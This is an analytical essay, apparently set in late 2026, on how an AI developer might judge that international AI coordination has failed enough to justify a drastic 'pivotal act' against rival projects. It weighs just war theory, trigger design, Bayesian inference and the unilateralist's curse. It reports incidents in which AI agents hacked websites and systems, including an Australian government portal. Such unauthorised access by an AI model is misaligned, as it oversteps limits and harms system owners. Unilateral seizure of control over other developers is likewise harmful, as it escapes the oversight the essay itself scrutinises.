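Two days earlier in Shenzhen, Donald Trump had spoken against global rules for AI while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said they agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working when VOA published *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In that accord, the United States and nine partners agreed to protect the supply of chips and other inputs. This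 shows that governments can coordinate on AI when they want to, though protecting the supply of these inputs is very different from limiting what companies do with them.

A developer that counted the absence of international coordination as failure would have concluded that coordination had failed on every day since AI research began. A developer that counted only the breach of an international limit would have found no failure, because no such limit exists. The table applies all four meanings of failure to the same facts.

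| Fact in December 2026 | Absence | Inadequacy | Breach | Poor prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty limits AI capability | Failure | No rules to assess | Nothing to break | Some evidence of failure |
| The EU can keep a model off its market | No failure within the EU | Failure, if the danger arises in testing or abroad | Undecided while the Commission examines the summer's incidents | Some evidence against failure |
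| California and New York require disclosure but cannot halt a model | No failure within those states | Failure | No bearing | Weak evidence either way |
| The EU postponed its high-risk duties | No bearing | Little bearing on catastrophic projects | No bearing | Slight evidence of failure |
| Democrats won both houses of Congress | No bearing | No bearing yet | No bearing | Some evidence against failure |

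### Deadlock now, agreement after a crisis

The most detailed recent case for pessimism comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (March 2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that the politics and economics of AI make binding international coordination "close to impossible" at present. In their view, the United States has no reason to restrain its AI industry by treaty because it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes, and other countries want access to the technology more than they want to regulate it.

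Governments are also badly outmatched by AI developers in money and expertise. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major companies spend in a week. Regulators mostly depend on what developers tell them or let them test. Governments disagree about basic facts too, and an agreement is hard to enforce if its parties dispute what counts as compliance.

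Some of these obstacles might be easier to overcome than others. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If inspectors could do this without seeing the confidential parts of a model, China's objection would be much weaker. The American objection would remain, since it doesn't depend on verification.

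Wilkinson and colleagues go on to argue that a serious AI crisis could make coordination feasible, because crises shorten deliberation, weaken vetoes and make inaction a worse option than agreement. A developer might miss this and read "close to impossible" as a declaration that the trigger condition has been met. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two nuclear safety conventions, although Cold War tensions had blocked binding cooperation until then. An observer in March 1986 could have described the deadlock accurately and still failed to predict the conventions. Deadlock describes how governments behave under present conditions, which can change faster than institutions usually do.

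Past crises give less reason for hope than the Chernobyl example suggests. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises have reliably produced some governance, but not reliably good governance, and that the opportunity closes as attention moves on. They study the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and treat the last largely as a warning. Three cases can't show how often crises lead to adequate rules. The content of the rules also matters. The 1986 conventions require countries to report nuclear accidents and help one another afterwards, but do not limit who may build a reactor. A similar agreement on AI might create an effective incident hotline without stopping any dangerous project.

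The summer of 2026 was a small test with mixed results. After the models' attacks, several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, and *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts. The Commission made its inquiries and American voters paid attention to AI, but in November the US president still opposed global rules. Perhaps the attacks did too little harm to bring about change. Wilkinson and colleagues expect change to come from rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm, and nobody died in the Hugging Face incident.

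### If the first crisis is the last

A crisis large enough to change governments' minds might also be too large to survive. After an irreversible loss of control, governments would have no chance to apply what they had learned. Mengesha makes a similar point in less extreme terms in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Regimes for nuclear safety and pandemics developed partly through lessons from disasters, over decades. If AI incidents become more severe and leave less time to respond, Mengesha argues, learning this way becomes undesirable or infeasible, so the ability to coordinate has to exist beforehand.

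Suppose, for illustration, that one in five first disasters would be unrecoverable, and that a survivable one would lead to an adequate agreement half the time. Waiting for a crisis would then lead to an adequate agreement in 40 percent of cases, catastrophe in 20 percent, and a survivable disaster with no adequate agreement in the remaining 40 percent. A developer that counted on a crisis to bring about coordination would be accepting all three possibilities, and it couldn't choose which kind of crisis came first. If AI systems froze the financial markets, for example, governments might write strict rules for AI in banking and leave superintelligence unregulated.

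This is a reason not to rely on a disaster, but it does not show that the developer should act before one. Preparation can improve the odds of coordination. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly, agreeing in advance on which risks are unacceptable, building tools for shutting models down, and improving what companies tell governments. A leading developer could help with most of these, particularly the last. If it has not, its low estimate of the prospects for coordination partly reflects its own choices.

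Coordinating before a disaster is also harder when people don't know how much it will take to prevent it. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate catastrophe. When they don't know the total needed, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate, because each is unsure how the others will respond. Developers and governments disagree about when AI becomes catastrophic, so they may underinvest in prevention in the same way. Better evidence about the danger could therefore make an agreement more likely, even if no one became more cooperative.

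### Last resort in just war theory

Just war theory, which concerns when war is morally permissible, usually includes a similar condition, that war must be a last resort. The political philosopher Michael Walzer objected that, taken literally, this would rule out every war. There is always something else to try, such as another diplomatic note or meeting, and nobody can know that the options have run out. Similarly, a developer required to exhaust every form of coordination could always propose one more summit, so the conditional proposal would in effect prohibit the act it is meant to permit.

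The usual fix is to ask whether the remaining alternatives have a reasonable chance of success. In 2001 an international commission on humanitarian intervention adopted a version of this test. States could leave some peaceful options untried, because there is often no time to try them all, but they needed reasonable grounds for believing that those options would have failed.

Much of the just-war principle of last resort carries over to the conditional proposal. The principle considers what the alternatives can still achieve, which supports judging coordination and governance to have failed when their prospects are poor. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force, so a developer would need grounds for rejecting each alternative, and years of disappointing summits would not be enough. Last resort is only one of several conditions for a just war. A state can run out of good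 alternatives and still lack a just cause, or be about to do more harm than it prevents. Likewise, failed coordination cannot make a drastic act right if the AI is unreliable.

The comparison with just war fails because the targets differ in what they have done. A just war is normally fought in defence against an aggressor. Walzer allows a state to strike first in some circumstances, but only against an enemy that clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so. A rival AI developer may intend no harm and may be obeying every law that applies to it. Stopping it by force looks more like preventive war, which is waged against a danger that may develop later and which most just war theorists reject. A defender of the act would have to argue that recklessness on this scale makes someone a legitimate target even without hostile intent, a substantial moral claim that the last-resort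 condition does not support.

Mistakes may also be harder to reverse for an AI developer than for a state deciding whether to go to war. A state that waits too long may lose territory or even a war, and most states have survived such losses. If a developer waits too long, there might be nobody left to try again, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence. But governments can end a mistaken war and withdraw, whereas a pivotal act has to have lasting effects to work. If the developer was wrong that coordination had failed, the mistake may be just as lasting, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence. Just war theory offers no settled way to weigh two irreversible errors against each other.

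### What a usable trigger would specify

A trigger worded only as "coordination has failed" could mean any of the four things, so a frightened developer could choose whichever had already happened. A usable trigger has to specify the threat, the deadline, the alternatives tried, the probability threshold and what would cancel it.

The description of the threat should identify the kind of project that would cause the catastrophe, what its AI would be able to do, and the evidence that its developers could not control it. "Rivals are racing" is too broad, because rivals may be racing towards something harmless or may be years away from building anything dangerous. The threat also determines what kind of coordination would be adequate. For example, a ban on releasing dangerous models might be enough against one project but useless against another whose AI could escape during training.

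The deadline should be the last moment at which coordination could still prevent that catastrophe. This need not be the date on which a developer expects to lose its commercial lead, though the developer may be tempted to use that date. The choice of deadline can determine whether coordination is judged to have failed. For example, a developer with a 2028 deadline would declare failure a year before the US–Chinese agreement in the AI Futures Project's plan was due.

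The developer needs a record of which alternatives it and others tried, and of its reasons for thinking that each untried one lacks a reasonable chance of working. If it had cited the Utah bill's failure in 2026 as proof that American legislation was hopeless, it would also have needed to record what happened to the bill's author.

The probability threshold also depends on the act's chance of ending well now and after a delay. Suppose that chance is *a* if the developer acts now and *b* if it waits and acts only after coordination fails. If coordination succeeds with probability *p*, waiting ends well with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so acting now is better only if *p* is below (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If the act has a 50 percent chance today and would still have a 40 percent chance after another year of talks, the developer should wait unless coordination has less than about a 17 percent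 chance. If the delay would reduce the act's chance to 10 percent, the threshold rises to about 44 percent.

This calculation treats the two good endings as equally good. Most people would prefer an agreed solution to an imposed one, which lowers the threshold. Overconfidence about acting now raises it. In the first example, a developer that thought acting now had a 60 percent chance of succeeding would raise the threshold from 17 to 33 percent, even though it had learned nothing new about governments.

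Even a precise threshold can be set in the wrong place. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. He wants companies and governments to file "if-then" plans in a public registry, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and how they would decide. Companies have resisted such precision because it limits their freedom under competitive pressure, though they already use some conditional rules. Mengesha describes one under which Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This resembles allowing a pivotal act once coordination has failed, because a rival's conduct releases a developer from a restriction, but the stakes are far lower.

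Finally, the trigger needs conditions that would cancel it, such as a new legal power to halt the dangerous project, inspections that the rival accepts, or evidence that the developer overestimated its own AI's reliability. It should also expire unless somebody renews it on current evidence. Otherwise a judgment made in March 2026, when Wilkinson and colleagues described the deadlock, would still have been in force after the November elections. Cancellation also has to be possible in practice. If preparations reach a point after which stopping would be more dangerous than finishing, the developer has to make its final judgment about coordination before that point, even if the official deadline is later.

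## Whether having the AI shows that governance has failed

Forecasting whether coordination will succeed is hard, and a developer would rather rely on something it could simply observe. Scott Alexander's 2022 reply to Critch seems to offer this, because it treats the developer's own AI as evidence about governance. The inference has three steps:

1. The developer has an AI that could destroy every competing AI project.
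2. Sufficient regulation would have prevented the developer from getting it.
3. Existing regulation is therefore insufficient.

Alexander says only that the developer should "update" towards this conclusion, meaning that the developer should think it more probable than before. This is sensible, because good laws sometimes fail and the second step is therefore too strong. The inference needs only the weaker claim that a developer is less likely to get such an AI when regulation is sufficient, and how far the developer should update depends on how much less likely.

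Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose governance has a 30 percent chance of being adequate, before anyone considers what developers have achieved. A particular developer has a 10 percent chance of reaching this capability if governance is adequate and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. Once the developer has the AI, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that governance is adequate:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.03 / 0.45 ≈ 0.07

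The large update from 30 to 7 percent depends on the 10 percent figure, which assumes that good rules would usually have stopped this developer. Suppose good rules would license careful developers and refuse careless ones, and that this developer is careful. Its chance of reaching the capability under adequate governance might then be 50 percent. The probability that governance is adequate would be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.42), or about 26 percent, which is so close to the original 30 that the developer has learned almost nothing about governance from having the AI.

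### Would good rules have stopped this developer?

Whether having a powerful AI shows that governance has failed depends on what the governance was meant to achieve. Barnett and Scher favour a global halt, under which nobody should have such an AI, so a developer having one would be nearly proof that the halt had failed. The Convergence researchers prefer cooperative development, which is supposed to result in a trustworthy developer having a powerful AI, so that developer having one would not by itself show failure.

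The conditional proposal permits the act only if the developer can trust its AI, but a sensible regulator would license the kind of developer that can show this. So the better a developer satisfies the alignment condition, the less it can infer from its own success about whether governance has failed. It needs to know whether the rules would stop a careless developer, and its own case is poor evidence about that.

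The developer could learn more from how it got the AI. Suppose that in the licensing example, its 50 percent chance of getting the AI under adequate governance consists of a 48 percent chance of getting it after serious inspections and a 2 percent chance of getting it with nobody checking. Under inadequate governance, the corresponding chances are 10 and 50 percent. A developer that nobody checked should then put the chance of adequate governance below 2 percent, while one that passed serious inspections should put it at about 67 percent. Two developers with the same AI should therefore draw opposite conclusions from having it. These numbers are again invented, but the general point doesn't depend on them. If a careful company never had to prove that its AI was safe, careless companies probably don't have to either.

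### The developer should have known earlier

Someone replied to Alexander that a functioning Bayesian, who revises probabilities as above, would have reached this position long before having the AI. This is right, as the first example shows. If the developer had failed to get the AI, it should have put the chance of adequate governance at about 49 percent. If it was 90 percent sure a year beforehand that it would get the AI, its estimate then should have been 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.49, or about 11 percent, assuming that the reasons for its confidence had no other bearing on governance. Getting the AI would then lower the estimate only from 11 to 7 percent.

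So if a developer announces, on the day its AI works, that regulation has failed, it mostly knew this a year earlier. It could have warned a government during that year, and whether it did should affect how one judges the announcement. The same commenter thought that AI regulation was basically non-existent in 2022 and would probably remain so. Anyone who agrees will already think the probability of regulation succeeding is close to zero, so the AI's arrival can't lower it much further.

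A bigger limitation is that the conclusion covers only existing regulation. The trigger should depend on what coordination can still achieve, and governments might replace rules that failed to stop one developer with rules that would stop the next. But Alexander also concludes that a developer in this position should believe that other developers are close behind and that AI capabilities are rising fast. If so, governments have little time to adopt better rules.

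The second conclusion is also questionable. The commenter pointed out that an AI might be able to disable competing projects without being extraordinarily capable in general, so having one doesn't necessarily mean that progress is very fast. A developer could check this against what it knows of its rivals. Even if time is short, the developer still has to estimate what governments would do if they knew what it knows.

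### Showing outsiders the evidence

Critch accepted that one safe AGI would not prevent a catastrophe if the world let every other project continue, but he denied that the group that built it must shut the others down itself. He wrote that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those people could then help to bring in regulation.

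If Critch is right, the second step of Alexander's inference has another weakness. Regulators can't prevent what they don't know about, so a developer that hides its progress may avoid regulation because of its secrecy. That would be poor evidence that governments are incapable of acting. A developer that shows officials what its AI can do, and then sees them do nothing, has much better evidence.

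Several people in the discussion doubted that demonstrations would help. One expected AI's attractive uses to create far more pressure to build it than its dangers would create to regulate it. Another noted that ordinary achievements, such as self-driving cars, had not alarmed anybody. A convincing demonstration would therefore have to show AI that was close to transformative, which could set off the arms race it was meant to prevent. Another worry was that a state might seize the AI as soon as it learned the AI existed.

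These risks limit what a developer should show and to whom. A private demonstration to a few officials might still be useful, and a developer could begin with capabilities well short of those needed for a pivotal act. But Critch didn't explain in detail how persuading outsiders would lead to effective law. He said that many workable options existed, and one reader who was unsure about this asked him to name three.

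### The example of gain-of-function research

John Wentworth made the same point with an example from biology. Gain-of-function research alters organisms to give them new or stronger properties, and the controversial kind makes dangerous germs spread more easily or cause worse disease. Wentworth observed that the world had not banned it, despite having plenty of ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations of what it could do. His example gives reason to doubt that demonstrations would lead governments to stop dangerous AI.

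He thought gain-of-function research should be the easier problem, because people know what plagues look like and no giant industry depends on the experiments. He thought the central problems with AI were the ones that are hard to notice. Yudkowsky similarly challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler.

The history up to 2022 mostly supported them. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals individually, and the research remained legal throughout.

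American policy has changed since then. Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens in 2023. In May 2024 the Biden administration published stricter rules for federally funded work, to take effect a year later. The day before they took effect, Donald Trump ordered officials to replace them. In the meantime, he suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and ended it in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight. Privately funded research stayed legal in most of the country, though Trump's order called for a strategy to limit it. Officials missed the September 2025 deadline for the replacement rules.

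So Wentworth's example is now weaker, but it hasn't become a success for Critch. The 2025 order came 14 years after the ferret experiments and followed a pandemic that many of the order's supporters blame on a laboratory, so it is hard to credit the demonstrations with much of the change. The order is also one country's decision about its own funding, which is far from governments jointly preventing the research. The episode suggests that governments can eventually restrict dangerous science, but only in part and too slowly for a developer with a rival six months behind.

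### How similar is AI?

Others in these discussions gave reasons why AI might be easier to regulate than gain-of-function research. One was that gain-of-function research falls under an established American health agency that dislikes taking advice from outsiders, whereas officials keep asking what to do about AI and getting conflicting answers. Another was that if AGI costs more than $1 billion to develop, fewer than 20 Western firms might be able to attempt it, and each would have an interest in reporting competitors that broke the rules. The person who made this second argument admitted that policy probably wouldn't help much if AGI became as easy to build as a hedge fund is to run.

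Someone also suggested that AI threatens governments directly, so a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a state should alarm its leaders more than a laboratory virus does. Someone replied that COVID-19 had put great strain on both the United States and China, yet neither had outlawed the research. The most important difference seems to be the money at stake, which supports Wentworth's view. The best argument on the other side is the small number of companies, as long as it stays small.

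A year after his comment, Wentworth withdrew part of his pessimism. He thought he should lose some credit as a forecaster, though perhaps not much, because the world had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities. There was still no ban, and he did not expect one.

In 2022, Critch replied to Yudkowsky that he didn't think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions. He wasn't predicting that regulation would work, and said that "from outside the universe" he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet. An outside observer's forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but people who could persuade governments do affect it by deciding whether to try. If they all conclude that governments are hopeless, none of them will try, and the resulting lack of regulation will seem to confirm their view.

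He also thought the pessimists had a systematic bias. Critch's *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* describes something like inherited trauma among people who worried about AI risk early. He believed it kept them from building trust with newcomers and encouraged small, highly adversarial groups. His evidence was his own impression of about 100 people, which isn't enough to establish how common the problem is. Another participant in a later discussion expected his community to make the opposite mistake and keep overestimating the sanity and integrity of the rest of the world. A developer couldn't use either impression to work out how far to adjust its forecast.

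### Governments after the summer of 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test, but only a partial one. The Hugging Face breach and Claude's attacks were both disclosed in July. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked websites, including an Australian government data portal. These incidents revealed a worrying ability while governments still had time to respond, which is roughly what Critch had in mind. But nobody had arranged them to persuade officials, and they did little lasting harm. They are also a reason not to trust such AI with anything drastic.

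Some governments responded within about three months. In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a one-page White House accord on safety standards. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

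The order of events alone doesn't show that the incidents caused any of this. The link is fairly convincing for the accord, because it calls for companies to prevent their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, which is what happened in the summer. The link is weaker for the American and Chinese dialogue, because the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says when the "next exchange" will take place, which suggests that the two countries were already talking. Prominent people in technology and politics had also spent weeks calling for stricter rules, so the incidents may have mattered mainly by adding to that pressure.

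One important American measure came before the breach, so it can't have been a response to it. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine the most capable models before their release. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, thinks he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. Anthropic had announced in April what Claude Mythos Preview could do, and that disclosure may have influenced the order. If so, the order supports Critch better than anything that followed the breach, since a company disclosed a dangerous capability and a government acted about two months later. But the law firm is only inferring Trump's motive, and he may have had others.

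### A fast response and a weak one

The accord requires little that an outsider could enforce. Companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Microsoft's chief executive and the head of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text leaves open turning the measures into law.

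Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a step away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the difference is one of emphasis. Still, after a summer of more alarming evidence, the White House chose to rely on the companies to police themselves, which is not what one would expect if stronger demonstrations produced stronger rules.

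The incident channel could reduce the danger of war by misunderstanding. If American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need some way to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The details were still unsettled in November. An investor wrote to the news agency AFP, in comments carried by The Straits Times, that the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. Even a perfect channel would only let the two countries tell each other about a dangerous project, and it wouldn't give either a right to stop one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

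The Shenzhen summit on 18 and 19 November changed little. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Straits Times also reported that two days before Trump arrived, his Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in data centres abroad. These limits complicate the forecast because they may slow a Chinese project without China's consent, which is a kind of governance, but they also give China a reason to distrust American proposals for a joint slowdown.

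The warnings persuaded at least one member of Congress to ask for much more. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that humanity could keep control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, reposted it, and VOA quotes her calling on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. An insider's warning had reached an outsider with some influence, much as Critch hoped, though one representative is far from a majority.

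So far, 2026 fits parts of both forecasts. Outsiders paid attention, and some governments moved much faster than they had on gain-of-function research, where the first American funding pause came three years after the ferret experiments. But Wentworth had asked how demonstrations would lead governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI, and nothing agreed since July would do that. A developer should not infer from the speed that adequate rules are close, or from five months of inadequate rules that none will come, particularly after incidents that did so little damage.

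Suppose that in December 2026 a developer in the United States had obtained an AI capable of a pivotal act. Having the AI would teach the developer almost nothing new about existing regulation, because anyone could read the accord and see that no official had the power to refuse. It might show that rivals were close and time was short, but it would also give the developer stronger evidence of the danger than any government had yet seen. The response to the Hugging Face breach is a poor guide to what governments would do with that evidence. To find out, the developer would have to show them the evidence and accept some risk that they would seize the AI or hurry to build their own.

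## Who would judge that coordination has failed

By default, the developer that has the AI will also decide whether coordination has failed. It has real qualifications for this, since it knows what its AI can do, follows its rivals closely, and can decide quickly. But it could misjudge the situation through honest error or self-interest, and these need different remedies.

A developer judging whether coordination has failed would have a conflict of interest. A finding of failure would permit it to stop its competitors, after which it might be the most powerful organisation in the world, at least for a while. If it wants to reach that conclusion, it can usually find evidence for it. Even a developer that wanted nothing for itself could misjudge a treaty's prospects. More information and a second opinion help with that kind of error, but not much with self-interest.

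Even the person judging can find it hard to tell the two apart. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it might be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, reproduces the message. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. The forecast has held up so far, but it was also very convenient for someone who wanted to start an AI project, and OpenAI has since done a good deal to make it true.

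A developer can cause the failure it later reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company also speeds up the field. He thinks this is worth it because such a company can raise its competitors' safety standards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence, and that the standards it encourages them to adopt are still woefully inadequate.

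A developer that raced is a poor judge of whether coordination has failed. Whoever decides has to ask whether coordination would still be failing if this developer slowed down, and the developer has an obvious reason to answer yes. But punishing it for racing by denying it the right to act would harm everyone else if the danger is real.

One way to detect self-interest in a finding that coordination has failed is to imagine that someone else would gain from it. Suppose the finding obliged the developer to hand its AI to a competent rival, which would then carry out the act. If the developer would now give the negotiations another six months, self-interest partly influenced its original finding. Fear can also bias leaders against finding failure. A pivotal act might land them in prison or start a war, so timid leaders could persuade themselves that a hopeless treaty was going well.

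### Soares on moral hazard

Nate Soares anticipated part of this problem in 2022, when he wrote that the situation posed an enormous moral hazard because whoever gains power over the future would be tempted to shape it to their own taste. His remedy is for the group to end the danger and leave the future's values to others. He thinks it shouldn't matter which group acts if it does the job correctly, because any of them would pass the future to much the same kind of process.

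If developers really meant to do this, they would gain much less from finding that coordination had failed, so Soares's answer reduces their self-interest in that finding. Some would remain, because the group would still hold enormous power until the handover, for which he sets no date. One reader who strongly endorsed his argument also objected that a future left free could contain torture, so somebody who cares above all about preventing suffering would find it hard to agree that the group should leave such things undecided.

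The answer is much less help against honest error. Two developers could be equally indifferent to power, yet one might give a treaty a 5 percent chance and the other 40 percent. They might hand over the future in the same way, but only the more pessimistic one would have stopped the talks to do it. So it matters who judges that coordination has failed, even if, as Soares hopes, it makes no difference who acts.

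### The unilateralist's curse

Honest error is more dangerous when several well-meaning developers may each act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of agents who all want only the common good, and who can each take an action that would significantly affect the others. If each follows their own judgment, the group will act more often than it should. Every agent's estimate of the action's value contains some error, and the outcome depends on whoever has the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high.

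Suppose coordination has not failed, and five developers each have an AI capable of a pivotal act. Each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that coordination has failed, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 41 percent. If three must agree before anyone acts, the chance of a wrong act falls to 0.9 percent.

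Requiring developers to agree that coordination has failed makes a real failure more likely to be missed. If each of five developers independently has a 70 percent chance of recognising the failure, at least one will do so 99.8 percent of the time, but three or more will do so only 84 percent of the time.

| Developers that must agree | Chance of acting when coordination has not failed | Chance of acting when it has |
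|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99.8% |
| Two | 8% | 97% |
| Three | 0.9% | 84% |
| Four | 0.05% | 53% |
| Five | 0.001% | 17% |

The best rule depends on how bad it is to miss a necessary act compared with carrying out a mistaken one. If coordination is as likely as not to have failed, requiring three developers to agree is better than letting any one act alone, unless a missed act is more than about two and a half times as bad as a mistaken one. People who expect extinction if nobody acts will say a missed act is far worse than that, but a mistaken act with an unreliable AI could also cause extinction. Requiring two developers to agree is easier to defend, because it is better than letting any one act alone unless a missed act is nearly twelve times as bad.

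The curse disappears if only one developer has a suitable AI, since the chance of a wrong act is then that developer's own 10 percent. But a lone developer can recreate the problem by reviewing the question repeatedly. With an independent 10 percent chance of error at each of five reviews, it would again have a 41 percent chance of acting wrongly at some point. A developer that plans to check every month therefore needs a stricter standard than one that plans to check once.

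### Being the only one who wants to act

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, discusses the winner's curse in auctions. Whoever wins an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer that finds it is the only one wanting to act should ask why the others don't.

In the example with five developers, suppose again that there is a 50 percent chance that coordination has failed. A developer that concludes it has failed, without knowing what the others concluded, should be 88 percent confident in that conclusion. If it learns that the other four considered the question and all disagreed, its confidence should fall to 8 percent. If one of the four agreed and three disagreed, its confidence should be 64 percent.

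The developer might reply that the others lack its evidence, which could be true, particularly if it has an AI they have never seen. A rival that hasn't thought about the question also doesn't count as disagreeing. But anyone who wants to ignore the majority can claim to have evidence the others lack, so a developer that makes this claim should explain why it can't show them what it knows.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

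The arithmetic so far holds only if the developers err independently, which they probably wouldn't. They read the same news about the same summit, hire from the same small group of people and may put the question to similar AIs. If their judgments were perfectly correlated, the chance of a wrong act would be 10 percent whether the rule required one of them or all five to judge that coordination had failed.

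In a milder case, there is a 50 percent chance that a shared piece of evidence leads all the developers to the same judgment, and otherwise they judge independently. The chance that at least one acts wrongly then falls from 41 percent to about 25 percent, but the chance that three wrongly agree rises from 0.9 percent to about 5 percent. Correlation makes it safer to let each developer decide alone and less safe to trust a vote. A fourth company with the same advisers adds little to a vote, while a single judge who uses different evidence may add more.

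### How far to conform

The published version of the argument, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone. Someone can follow it by discussing the question with the others, lowering their confidence because the others disagree, or deferring to a vote or an institution.

A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that the three philosophers concede that the historical record does not support their principle. Dissidents and inventors have often done good by ignoring everybody else. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but it has less force here. Most of the harm that stubborn individuals did in the past was recoverable, and the record could not include a mistake that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

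### Other possible judges

A developer could give the decision to someone else or at least require their consent. The ratings in the table are rough and could change, especially if governments gain new powers.

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Good on its own company if managers are candid | Weak | Days | Over the company only |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Good on one company's AI, poor on politics | Fairly good | Weeks, unless already prepared | Little beyond publishing |
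| Government | Good on politics, poor on AI | Independent of the company but judging its own record | Usually slow | Strong at home |
| Several developers jointly | Good on AI, patchy on one another | Conflicting interests | Slow if they distrust one another | Over themselves only |
| The AI as adviser | Potentially the best | Unknown | Minutes | None |

A board can refuse its managers' plans but may hesitate to. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, a four-person safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can stop a model's release but may lack the will. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. In practice, employees and investors can therefore overrule a board.

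Public ownership complicates the judgment further. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A public company's directors would be deciding in secret whether to take an action that might make its shares worthless or make the company more powerful than its regulators.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, assess its models and safety practices. A month later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That finding is direct evidence about how much time is left for coordination, and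 it didn't come from the company with a stake in the answer. But METR learns little about whether Congress will pass a law by studying Anthropic's models. Evaluators embedded in several companies could at least compare them, which no developer can do for itself.

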